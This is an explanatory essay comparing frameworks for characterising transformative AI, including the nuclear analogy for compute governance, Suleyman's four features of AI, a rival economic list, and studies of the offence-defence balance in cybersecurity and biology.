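# Frameworks for characterising transformative AI

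## What it means to characterise a technology

A framework for characterising transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is a short list of properties or categories that an author uses to describe what kind of technology AI is and to argue for a policy. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be very large and hard to reverse. Authors set different thresholds for this, so disputes over whether AI is "transformative" are sometimes only about the threshold.

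Seven accounts recur in the policy debate. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, lists four features of AI (asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy). "The AI Power Paradox", an essay he co-wrote, derives rules for governments from similar features. Many economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Some researchers grade AI by the size of its effects on society. Others rank systems by how well they perform compared with people. A related approach gives each AI agent a profile, with separate entries for properties such as autonomy and generality. Legislators write characteristics into law as thresholds, and a model that passes one triggers a duty. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a normal technology, whose effects arrive only as fast as people and institutions put it to use.

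### Why policy arguments start from a description

Governments have to make decisions about a new technology before they have much experience of it, so they reason from what it resembles. According to the American research institute RAND, people already use analogies to justify proposals for governing AI. RAND's study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. If AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor, an international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit it. If the risks are minimal, light governance like the Internet's may be enough. If AI is easy to obtain and still very risky, genetic engineering is the better model. Most of the disagreement about policy is therefore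 about which of these conditions AI meets.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) uses the well-known drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit to illustrate how the same AI systems can be viewed in two ways. If we view AI as an instrument that people deploy, the usual tools (liability after the fact, separate rules for each sector) look adequate. Those tools look feeble if we view AI systems as actors that shape outcomes no single person controls.

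The way something is described can influence which policies people support. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected evidence of this in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published by the Institute for Law & AI. In a 2011 experiment, researchers described crime to some participants as a beast and to others as a virus. The "beast" group leaned more towards law-and-order measures, while the "virus" group gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. The effect was modest, and most people in both groups still favoured law and order. Effects on institutions may last longer. The American military treated computer networks as a "space", a domain of conflict like land, sea and air, which helped to bring about a separate Cyber Command. In AI law, a regulator who calls AI systems "products" can apply product-safety law immediately, but that law doesn't cover risks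 that arise while a developer is still building the system.

The choice of definition also affects which systems regulators look at. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) compared AI researchers' definitions with those in policy documents. Researchers tended to define AI by ideal thinking or behaviour, while policy documents tended to define it by human thinking or behaviour. Definitions based on human likeness fit hypothetical machines best, and the worry in 2019 was that they would draw regulators' attention away from systems already in use. Some of what was hypothetical then is now on sale, so this worry is less pressing, but definitions still determine what laws cover.

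### Four things a description can be about

Software security provides an illustration. Anyone who holds a trained AI model can copy it at almost no cost, which is a property of the technology. If one particular model, tested in one month, finds a flaw in a widely used operating system, that is an ability of a system. If criminals then shut down more hospitals than they did the year before, that is an effect on society. How long hospitals take to install a fix is a fact about the institutions that absorb the technology.

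Each of these four kinds of description requires different evidence. An engineer can establish the property, and a tester can establish the ability. The effect shows up in statistics, usually late and mixed with other causes. Learning about the institutions requires studying hospitals, and may not require looking at AI at all. The four also don't reliably predict one another. A model may find a thousand software flaws and do no harm because defenders ran it first, but where nobody installs patches, even a mediocre model may do a great deal of harm.

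Existing schemes draw some of these distinctions. Maas sorts 55 analogies for AI into five categories: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and its unintended impacts. The first two roughly match properties and the last matches effects, but no category is devoted to receiving institutions. The checklist in the International Science Council's *A guide for policy-makers* (2024) separates a system's characteristics, such as its data, type of model and level of autonomy, from its consequences for wellbeing, the economy, the environment and geopolitics. Makrehchi (2025) gives institutions more attention in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, which proposes a test of absorption. If labour markets, schools and the law adapt to AI within years, he takes this as continuity with earlier technologies; if AI overwhelms them within months, he considers a break with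 the past more likely. The result therefore depends as much on these institutions as on the technology.

Arguments about AI often change subject unnoticed, for example from a model's abilities to its effects. "This model passes the bar examination" describes an ability, but "This model will replace lawyers" predicts an effect that also depends on clients, courts, insurers and professional rules, about which the examination gives no information. The word "AI" makes such shifts easier. STOA (2021), the European Parliament's panel on science and technology, pointed out that defining "AI" by apparent performance, without mentioning applications or techniques, lets the term refer to almost anything "from thermostats to 'terminators'", whether or not it exists.

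### Models, agents, compute and weights

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer sets by training the model on data. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) takes a narrower definition from Anderljung and colleagues, which covers highly capable models whose abilities could be dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. When a better model appears, the old one stops being a frontier model under the first definition, even though it is no safer than before.

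An AI agent is a system, usually built on such a model, that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Its autonomy is the extent to which it does so without human direction or approval at each step. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), people say that agents "plan", "decide" and "reason" because policymakers have no other ready vocabulary for what these systems do and developers use the same words in their marketing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends terms that describe a system's proven capabilities rather than its supposed nature. One such description is "The agent completed the task in forty steps without approval."

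Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that training compute grows with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of times the developer reuses the data. Training takes specialised chips, often thousands in one data centre. Running a finished model takes far less compute.

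An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse a request or close an account. A developer who has published a model's weights has no such control over someone running a private copy, and cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

### From description to policy: the case of nuclear weapons

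Nuclear weapons offer a fairly successful inference from a description to a policy, and the steps are easy to see.

1. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium or on plutonium (a property of the technology).
2. Those materials are scarce, and inspectors can find and count them (an extra premise).
3. Governments can therefore partly enforce a limit on the spread of the weapons (a policy).

Specialists do not dispute the first step. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on a proposed production ban, highly enriched uranium and plutonium are the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons. But a technology's dependence on an ingredient does not imply that a treaty to stop its spread could be enforced. No treaty could stop the spread of bread, for example, even though bread depends on flour.

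Uranium ore occurs all over the world, though mostly in traces, as CFR Education's *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* notes. But enriched uranium is scarce. Enrichment is the industrial process that raises the share of the isotope whose nuclei split easily. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in its *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*, called producing the material the most difficult step in making a weapon. President Truman spoke of "two great plants and many lesser works" when he announced the bombing of Hiroshima, a passage that Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues quote to convey the size of the effort.

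Enriched material can also be tracked. Sastry and colleagues describe a control system in which authorities record who makes the material, where it goes and how its owners use and dispose of it. The authorities back these records with export controls, serial numbers, remote monitoring and inspections, many of which rely on uranium and plutonium being radioactive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that states make their commitments in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies them.

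The word "partly" in the third step matters. The technologies that make reactor fuel can also make explosive material, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains, so a state with a civilian programme is already partway to a military one. North Korea built up its arsenal in part through illegal supply networks. However, Sastry and colleagues count no case of nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, and they partly credit the controls. The inference doesn't rely on the destructiveness of the weapons, which is the reason for wanting a limit but has no bearing on whether a limit would hold.

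If AI is compared to nuclear weapons, the nearest thing to enriched uranium is the advanced chip, or the data centre full of them. Sastry and colleagues argue that large concentrations of chips are detectable, that sellers can deny them to a buyer, that officials can count them, and that very few firms make them. On the last point, AI looked easier to control than uranium in 2024, because some steps in chip production had a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control had between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

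The same researchers identify two places where the parallel fails. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they detect uranium. The more serious failure concerns weights, because someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain uranium, while someone who downloads a model's weights skips the expensive step of training. The extra premise therefore more or less holds for making a new frontier model, but fails for copying one that a developer has released. This leaves a weaker conclusion. Governments may be able to influence who trains the most capable models and delay the spread of a capability, but controlling chips will not stop people from using weights that are already public. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists copied weights among the limits of the nuclear parallel.

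Not everyone accepts that the premise fails. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes extending nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability, to AI. States would keep chips in legitimate hands, developers would guard weights and research secrets, and safeguards in the models would restrict what users can do. This reply is coherent, but it makes the premise depend on secrecy. Unlike enriched uranium, which is hard to make whatever anyone decides, weights stay scarce only while everyone who holds them keeps them secret. The history of the Manhattan Project suggests that such secrecy would be hard to maintain. Hatz reports Toby Ord's conclusion that key ideas about AI would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos.

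A technology can also be difficult to inspect. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe identify two features of a technology that affect whether states can agree on arms control: how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into military organisations and the civilian economy. An essay in War on the Rocks applies the idea to biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and places the chips used for frontier AI "uneasily between the cases". Nuclear inspectors can work without seeing much of the valuable research behind centrifuges or missiles, but Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cautions that it is unclear whether AI inspectors could do the same, since they might need some access to source code or to the models themselves.

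Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, thinks critics of the analogy prove less than they suppose, because the comparison has other uses that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike: it supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides warnings from policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. She is right about those uses, but they do not repair the second step, and anyone who wants the third step needs a different premise to replace the second.

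### Three tests for a framework

The nuclear case suggests three questions to put to any account of what AI is.

One test for an account of a technology is whether the properties it names can be observed. An account passes if two people who disagree about policy could look at the same evidence and agree on whether a property is present, and ideally on how much of it there is. The enrichment level of uranium passes easily because it is a percentage. *Mind The Gap* quotes a bank's claim that its system pursues "goals with intelligent initiative", which fails because no measurement would settle whether the initiative is intelligent. Many properties fall between these two, such as those that can be observed only years after a government had to act.

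One test of a characterisation is whether its properties set AI apart from other technologies. They pass if they hold for AI and hold much less, or not at all, for the technologies the author contrasts it with. "Dual-use" fails on its own because, as the International Science Council observes, virtually every technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. A combination of properties may be unusual even if each one is common. A property that fails this test can still be useful, because if AI shares a trait with electricity, for example, the history of electricity becomes evidence about AI.

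A policy follows from a description of a technology if the author states the extra premises and there is reason to believe them. The argument fails if a reader can accept the whole description and reject the policy without contradiction. For example, people who compare AI with computer security say that publishing research that others might misuse helps defenders, because disclosing a software flaw has traditionally led to its repair. Maas replies that this cannot be assumed for AI, where the weakness under attack may be social and there may be no patch to install. Both sides can agree on what a model does and still disagree about the offence-defence balance (whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more), which a description of the model alone cannot settle.

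## Suleyman's four features: asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy

Mustafa Suleyman's list comes from *The Coming Wave* (2023), a book for general readers that he wrote with Michael Bhaskar. They describe a "wave" of new technologies centred on AI and synthetic biology, which is the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones. They argue that this wave will be unusually hard to contain. By containment they mean the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". The four features, which the glossary calls "unique characteristics" of the wave, are meant to explain why containment is so hard. The 2025 paperback adds an afterword, but its glossary lists the same four.

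### What each feature means

Asymmetry is the power of a small actor or input to cause effects far out of proportion to its size. The main example in *The Coming Wave* comes from the Russian advance into Ukraine in early 2022. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a mixed group of software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers fixed small explosives to drones and used them to destroy vehicles and a supply base. The Russian force then retreated. This contrasts with wars in which stopping a large army took another large army. In a summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Bhaskar and Suleyman extend this contrast to technology in general, noting that steam-powered factories, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants cost so much that only governments and a rich elite could build them, whereas almost anyone will be able to use the new tools.

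This contrast holds for using an AI model, but not for training a frontier model, which still takes a very rich company. The drone story also has little to do with AI, since the drones were consumer products. They also may not have been the only cause of the retreat.

A second case in the book is WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals in 2017 and did up to $8 billion of damage worldwide. Its makers used software that had leaked from an American security service, and Suleyman and Bhaskar call the result "uncontained asymmetry in action". Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old hacker, noticed an unregistered web address in the program's code, bought it for $10.69 and found that this let him hold the attack back while Microsoft sent out repairs. Asymmetry can therefore help defenders as well as attackers, so it does not settle the offence-defence balance.

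Hyper-evolution is Suleyman's word for improvement much faster than that of earlier technologies. Computing has improved this way for decades, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. Suleyman and Bhaskar claim that the same pace is now spreading to physical things, which have always been slower to revise than code. Their examples include the steep fall in the cost of reading DNA, and benchtop machines that make DNA to order and cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. In AI, they point to models that grew from hundreds of millions of parameters to trillions in a few years. These figures measure price and size, so they are only indirect evidence of how much more people can do with the technology.

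Omni-use is Suleyman's word for a technology so general that people can put it to almost any purpose, good or bad. He prefers it to "dual-use", which he thinks is too weak. The main example is drug discovery, where AI programs search a vast range of possible molecules for treatments. Someone could use a similar search to look for poisons. Suleyman and Bhaskar accept that older technologies also have multiple uses. A knife can chop onions or kill people, and the Nuremberg rallies and the Beatles both used microphones. But they argue that the new technologies differ in how fast people build them into other things, how widely they spread, how easily developers can break them into reusable parts, and how powerful and broad their applications are.

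The last feature, autonomy, distinguishes the new technologies from older tools, which did nothing until someone used them. Some cars can already drive themselves through traffic in certain settings. People still give AI systems their objectives, but the systems can find strategies that nobody specified. The book's claim is weaker in the first chapter, where Suleyman and Bhaskar write that the new technologies are increasingly autonomous "in some respects", than in the seventh, where they claim a degree of autonomy beyond any previous technology. They also propose testing for a high degree of autonomy by seeing whether an AI system can make a million dollars on the internet on its own, a result that people could agree on even if they disagreed about policy.

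The chapter also discusses opacity under the heading of autonomy, but engineers' inability to explain in detail how a system they built works is a separate property. A bank's credit-scoring model may be impossible to explain even though it takes no action, while any engineer can explain a thermostat, which acts all day without approval. The two properties also need different remedies, because requiring human approval limits a system's autonomy but does not make it easier to understand.

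### The argument about containment

The book's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Almost every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads around the world in a wave.
2. AI and synthetic biology are at the centre of the next wave, and the four features make it harder to contain than earlier ones.
3. Rivalry between states, the prospect of profit and the open culture of research push the wave on, whatever regulators do.
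4. Containment therefore looks impossible.
5. Without containment, misuse or accidents could cause a catastrophe. If governments try to prevent this by watching everyone, the result is a dystopia. Giving up new technology is no way out either, because stagnant societies tend to collapse.
6. Containment must therefore be possible.

The last step does not follow logically, because needing containment does not make it possible. The authors know this, and title their first chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" and their thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". They offer ten steps that might change conditions enough to give containment a chance, though Suleyman admits that the plan might fail. The steps start with technical safety measures and audits, move to company structures, government licences and treaties, and end with social movements and an effort to make all the steps work together.

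The historical evidence for the first step is good, though not perfect. The Ottoman Empire tried to keep out the printing press and failed. Nuclear weapons are the obvious difficulty. Bill Gates (2024), in *My favorite book on AI*, endorses the book's diagnosis but notes that physical security and strict controls on access could contain nuclear weapons. Those controls relied on the scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium, and none of the four features concerns dependence on scarce inputs. A technology could have all four and still need chips that only one company can make. One of the book's ten steps is to use such choke points to buy time, so part of its remedy relies on a property that is not among the four features.

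Each feature could make containment harder. If small groups can do great harm, the authorities have more people to watch. If a technology improves quickly, rules go out of date. A ban on a very general technology would prevent its benefits along with its harms. If systems act on their own, controlling their owners may not be enough.

*The Coming Wave* argues that containment nearly always fails. Ploughs and pottery spread around the world, though they were neither asymmetric nor autonomous. The four features therefore can't be the main reason to expect containment to fail this time. They are better reasons to expect that the technology will spread faster than earlier ones did and that a failure to contain it will do more damage.

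Another difficulty is that the book uses "containment" in a strong sense and a weak one. In a passage of the third chapter that the publisher reprinted as *From the Page* (2025), containment includes the ability, in some circumstances, to stop a technology from spreading. In the thirteenth chapter, a technology is contained if people know, manage and mitigate the ways it can fail. Cars spread everywhere, so nobody contained them in the strong sense. But governments have contained them fairly well in the weak sense through licences, safety standards and traffic law, even though crashes and pollution continue. The historical evidence that technologies spread counts against strong containment, but it doesn't show that weak containment is impossible, and most of the ten steps aim at something closer to the weak kind.

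### Which features belong to AI

The four features describe a whole wave of technologies, so a reader interested in AI has to separate the evidence about AI from the rest. Much of the book's most alarming evidence for asymmetry concerns biology. Suleyman recalls a seminar at which a professor, after describing the falling price of DNA machines, said that a single person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". If that is true, the asymmetry comes from the ability of pathogens to copy themselves, though an AI model might help someone to design one.

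Hyper-evolution and omni-use apply to both technologies. AI is probably the more general, because people can use it for anything that involves language, images or calculation, including biology research.

Of the four features, autonomy is the most specific to AI. An engineered organism can reproduce and evolve on its own after release, which makes it hard to control, but it doesn't pursue a task. The other three features mostly concern what people might do with a technology, and governments have long experience of restraining people. Autonomy complicates containment because a system might do something its owner did not want, which laws against misuse are poorly suited to address.

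### Earlier technologies with the same features

The glossary describes these properties as "unique". The scores below are rough judgements of whether they set AI apart, and a reader could dispute several of them.

| Technology | Asymmetry | Hyper-evolution | Omni-use | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Yes | No | No | No |
| Electricity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Printing press | Yes | No | Partly | No |
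| Computers and the internet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Synthetic biology | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Dynamite lets one person do the damage of many, but it has few uses and changed little after its invention. Electricity has a vast range of uses and is one of 24 general-purpose technologies in a historical count that Suleyman and Bhaskar cite, so by their own evidence highly general technologies have appeared many times before. The printing press gave a few printers the means to challenge the Catholic Church, and it could print any text but do nothing else. Nuclear weapons are only partly asymmetric, because a small amount of material can destroy a city but a small group has great trouble obtaining it.

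The four features distinguish AI clearly from dynamite, but only by degree from computing, the technology it grew out of. WannaCry is an example of asymmetry from ordinary software, Suleyman equates the pace of hyper-evolution with that of software, and computers are among the most general machines. A computer worm even has some autonomy, because it spreads from machine to machine with nobody approving each step. But a worm follows fixed instructions, while an AI agent can work out for itself how to reach a goal.

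A large enough difference of degree can still justify a new policy. For example, cars and bicycles are both vehicles, but only driving a car requires a licence. The argument then depends on how much faster, more general or more autonomous AI is, which we can't know from the list without measurements.

### A rival list from 2026

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, also give four features of AI. They are economists and environmental researchers who favour "post-growth" policies, meaning policies that put wellbeing and environmental limits ahead of growth in rich countries. Their list is as follows:

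- AI is a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity.
- It directly replaces mental work such as writing and reasoning, where earlier technological revolutions mainly replaced physical labour.
- It can make decisions, and some systems already act without human intervention.
- It has the potential to improve itself repeatedly, with each improvement making the next one easier.

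Generality (Suleyman's "omni-use") and autonomy remain from his list, but asymmetry does not. Hyper-evolution is replaced by a claim about its possible cause, that the technology contributes to its own improvement. The two differ because a technology can also improve quickly through human effort alone. The replacement of mental work is new to the list, although Suleyman and Bhaskar discuss it at length elsewhere in their book, describing AI tools as "fundamentally labor replacing" in the long run.

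The lists differ partly because they have different purposes. Suleyman wants to explain why a wave of technologies is hard to contain, so it matters to him that small groups could do great harm. O'Neill and colleagues want to explain why AI is likely to transform society, and they worry mainly about what large companies will do with it in an economy built around growth, so asymmetry is less relevant to them. Their list also covers only AI, so it can include mental work, which would make no sense as a feature of synthetic biology.

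The features on the newer list are somewhat more distinctive. The first is not, since O'Neill and colleagues themselves compare it with steam and electricity, and the second is less new than it sounds, because calculators and spreadsheets replaced mental work long ago. Self-improvement is the strongest candidate. O'Neill and colleagues claim that no previous technology could accelerate its own development autonomously. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but the engineers directed the work. The word "potential" weakens this criterion, because two people can look at the same system and disagree about what it might become.

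The policies also differ. O'Neill and colleagues propose treating AI as a commons, capping the resources it uses, and favouring AI tools over AI agents. Only the last proposal is closely linked to one of the four features, autonomy. The others depend on O'Neill and colleagues' view of economic growth, which someone could reject while accepting all four features.

### Reviewers and "pessimism aversion"

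Military reviewers have disagreed about *The Coming Wave*. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, in a review for Air University, thinks it overstates the threat from AI and synthetic biology. He says it focuses on worst cases and neglects the possibility that societies will adapt gradually. He also calls most, if not all, of Suleyman's ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of bureaucracy and cost. Suleyman partly concedes this last objection, writing that containment is not possible in the world as it stands.

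Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in a review of *The Coming Wave* for the American military journal Joint Force Quarterly, take nearly the opposite view. They call the book's account of the containment problem "spot on" but think its remedy relies too heavily on the nation-state. They argue that no single state can contain powers that almost anyone will have, so containment must be international, even if states must give up some sovereignty. This criticism is a little unfair, since the book's ten steps include treaties and possibly new global institutions. But the reviewers do identify a real tension in the book, because competition between states is one of the forces that make containment look impossible, and the same states would have to do the containing.

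Some civilian reviewers questioned the evidence. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who reviewed the book for the Washington Post and mostly admired it, objected that Suleyman takes exponential progress for granted. Andrew Gregory, in Raspberry Pi's official magazine, expected AI to produce winners and losers rather than the end of civilisation, and found the book "ultimately unconvincing".

Suleyman expects such readers to object that change is more gradual than he thinks, that this is another cycle of hype, and that societies cope with crises better than he allows. He replies that many of them suffer from "pessimism aversion", which he and Bhaskar define as a tendency, especially among elites, to ignore, play down or reject accounts that seem too negative.

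Suleyman may well be right that the tendency exists. But it can only explain why someone disbelieves a warning, not whether the warning is true, because people can disbelieve true and false warnings for the same emotional reasons. A critic could equally say that founders of AI companies overrate AI's importance. Suleyman admits to a bias of that kind, but this doesn't show that he is wrong.

The two meetings that gave him the idea illustrate the problem. At the first, he told a group of technology founders that AI would put large numbers of people out of work, and they asked why economic indicators showed no sign of it. At the second, the seminar on DNA machines, people said that dangerous diseases must be hard to make and that someone could surely secure the databases and the equipment. Suleyman says the second audience refused to face the facts. Perhaps they did, but their psychology has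 no bearing on whether such diseases are hard to make, which is a question for biologists.

The book has better replies than this one. In the sixth chapter, Suleyman and Bhaskar grant that scepticism and pessimism aversion are "not unreasonable" given the uncertainty, but they point to how quickly the technologies are developing. Suleyman also made a checkable forecast, writing in 2023 that AI looked set to reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years. According to O'Neill and colleagues, AI systems now match or exceed the average person on tests of reading, advanced science and competition mathematics. They also cite an assessment across ten areas of mental ability that gave GPT-4 (2023) 27% and GPT-5 (2025) 57%, with poor results on long-term memory. This progress is uneven, but it fits Suleyman's view better than the expectation that the technology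 would stall.

His other good reply is that even a slim chance of an engineered pandemic or a devastating cyberattack deserves urgent attention. A reader can accept this and still think he exaggerates the odds. The argument is a reason to act, but it gives little help in choosing what to do, because Suleyman believes that strict control and a halt to new technology also carry grave risks.

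## How the four features stand up to measurement

Suleyman and Bhaskar support the four features mostly with examples, but researchers have measured something close to each one. The figures on hyper-evolution are fairly good. Asymmetry is much harder to measure, because the harm a small group can do depends on its victims' defences as well as its tools.

### Asymmetry in software security

A direct measure of asymmetry would divide the harm attackers cause by the resources they use. Nobody has good figures for either, so researchers usually study the contest between attackers and defenders instead. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model a conflict with a function F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. They ask what happens when both sides invest more but the ratio between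 their investments stays the same.

Doubling spending on both attack and defence may change the outcome, even though the ratio stays the same. If $3 million of attack is just enough to beat $1 million of defence, $6 million may not be enough to beat $2 million. Before the Second World War, France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but, partly because of the cost, left a gap along Belgium, which the German army exploited. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap.

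Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same idea to software. Suppose a program has a fixed number of flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. Defenders repair the flaws they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss. If each side finds any given flaw with probability p, the share of flaws open to attack is p(1 − p) on average. For a program with 100 flaws, this gives the following results.

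| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws attackers find | Of these, flaws defenders also find | Flaws open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 |

Both sides improve equally from each row to the next. At first this helps attackers, because two people searching a large program rarely find the same flaw. Later it helps defenders, who by then have found nearly everything an attacker could find. If AI makes everyone better at finding flaws, software could become less safe for a while and then much safer.

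The table also helps with an older dispute over whether defenders gain much by hunting for flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that they gain little, since attackers would probably never have found the same flaws. His argument holds in the top row, where the defenders' work removes one of the attackers' ten flaws, but not in the bottom row, where it removes 81 of 90.

In the model, programmers add no new flaws and the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Neither assumption is realistic. New flaws favour attackers, so defenders need to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

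The assumption that defenders repair every flaw they find is more doubtful. If they repair only half, the number open to attack is 100p(1 − p/2), which is 9.5 when p is 0.1, 37.5 when it is 0.5 and 49.5 when it is 0.9. This number never falls as p rises, so the stage that favours defenders never arrives, however good the tools become. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the related point that the eventual advantage to defenders depends on companies investing in defence.

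People in the industry disagree about how fast defenders can move. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

The amount of repair work is growing quickly. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI trends, counted around 1,550 serious flaws that major organisations published in June 2026. That was more than three times the monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have since started programmes to secure critical software before criminals get similar models. If the programmes work, they will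 move defenders down the table, but only where someone installs the repairs.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares a defender's spending on finding flaws early, which makes a break-in less likely, with spending on faster response, which shortens any break-in that happens. When attacks are extremely cheap, the best plan in the model puts all the extra money into response. When attacks cost twice as much, the best plan splits the money between the two. At one threshold, deterring attackers costs 2.58 units if the defender can invest in both and 3.40 if response speed is fixed. The exact figures depend on the chosen parameters, but the result is a reason not to spend everything on finding flaws.

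Cheap attacks are less alarming if defenders have several safeguards. If an attack must get past all of them and each stops nine attempts in ten, adding another such safeguard offsets a tenfold increase in attacks. This works only if the safeguards fail independently, and an AI agent that learns from its failures might find a method that defeats several at once.

None of this gives a single figure for whether AI favours attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that defining one balance is probably not feasible, because people use the term for several outcomes, including the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of the operation. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the balance makes sense only for specific operations between specific adversaries. A claim that AI is "asymmetric" is therefore incomplete unless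 it specifies who is attacking whom, and for what purpose.

Evidence about actual harm is reassuring so far, though crude. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls of American adults in June and September 2026 showed no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5. Such polls can miss attacks on companies and hospitals, and three months is a short time. According to Epoch AI, sceptics also point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its launch led to no catastrophe.

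Statistics on how intruders get in are less comforting. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) summarises a study of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. Intruders got in through a software flaw in 31% of cases and with stolen passwords or other credentials, previously the leading route, in 13%. But most of these breaches probably happened before the strongest models of 2026 came out, so the change is weak evidence about AI.

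### Asymmetry in biology

More investment on both sides does not always end up helping defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe give missiles as a likely exception. If an attacker fires twice as many missiles at a ship and the ship fires twice as many interceptors, each interceptor is as likely to miss as before, so twice as many missiles hit. The ship could avoid this only by filling the sky with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Defenders eventually win if they can cover every route of attack and covering a route is enough to block it.

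Biology may not meet these conditions. Programmers can usually repair a flaw once they find it, but identifying a dangerous virus doesn't give scientists a vaccine. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable AI system for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for poisons designed with a weaker system. If so, responsible developers would need to do more than stay ahead of everyone else.

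The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons were easy to make from ordinary materials. Some people would have used them, because any large population includes a few who want to cause mass destruction, and no police force could have watched everyone.

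Bostrom hypothesises that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, there is no reliable way to solve serious coordination problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom regards whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

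The argument explains why a long record of manageable inventions is only limited reassurance, since a civilisation would have such a record right up to the black ball. However, it doesn't help us estimate how many black balls the urn contains. It also gives little weight to defences, although a later invention may protect people against an earlier one. Bostrom's general remedies, much stronger preventive policing and global governance, are themselves dangerous. Extremely effective policing might require something close to the universal surveillance that Suleyman and Bhaskar call a dystopia. A reader who thinks black balls are rare could reasonably reject such surveillance.

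Experiments can partly settle whether AI is bringing such a capability within ordinary people's reach. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial so far, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen requests. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance in a real laboratory, on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that scientists commonly use as a laboratory tool.

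The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

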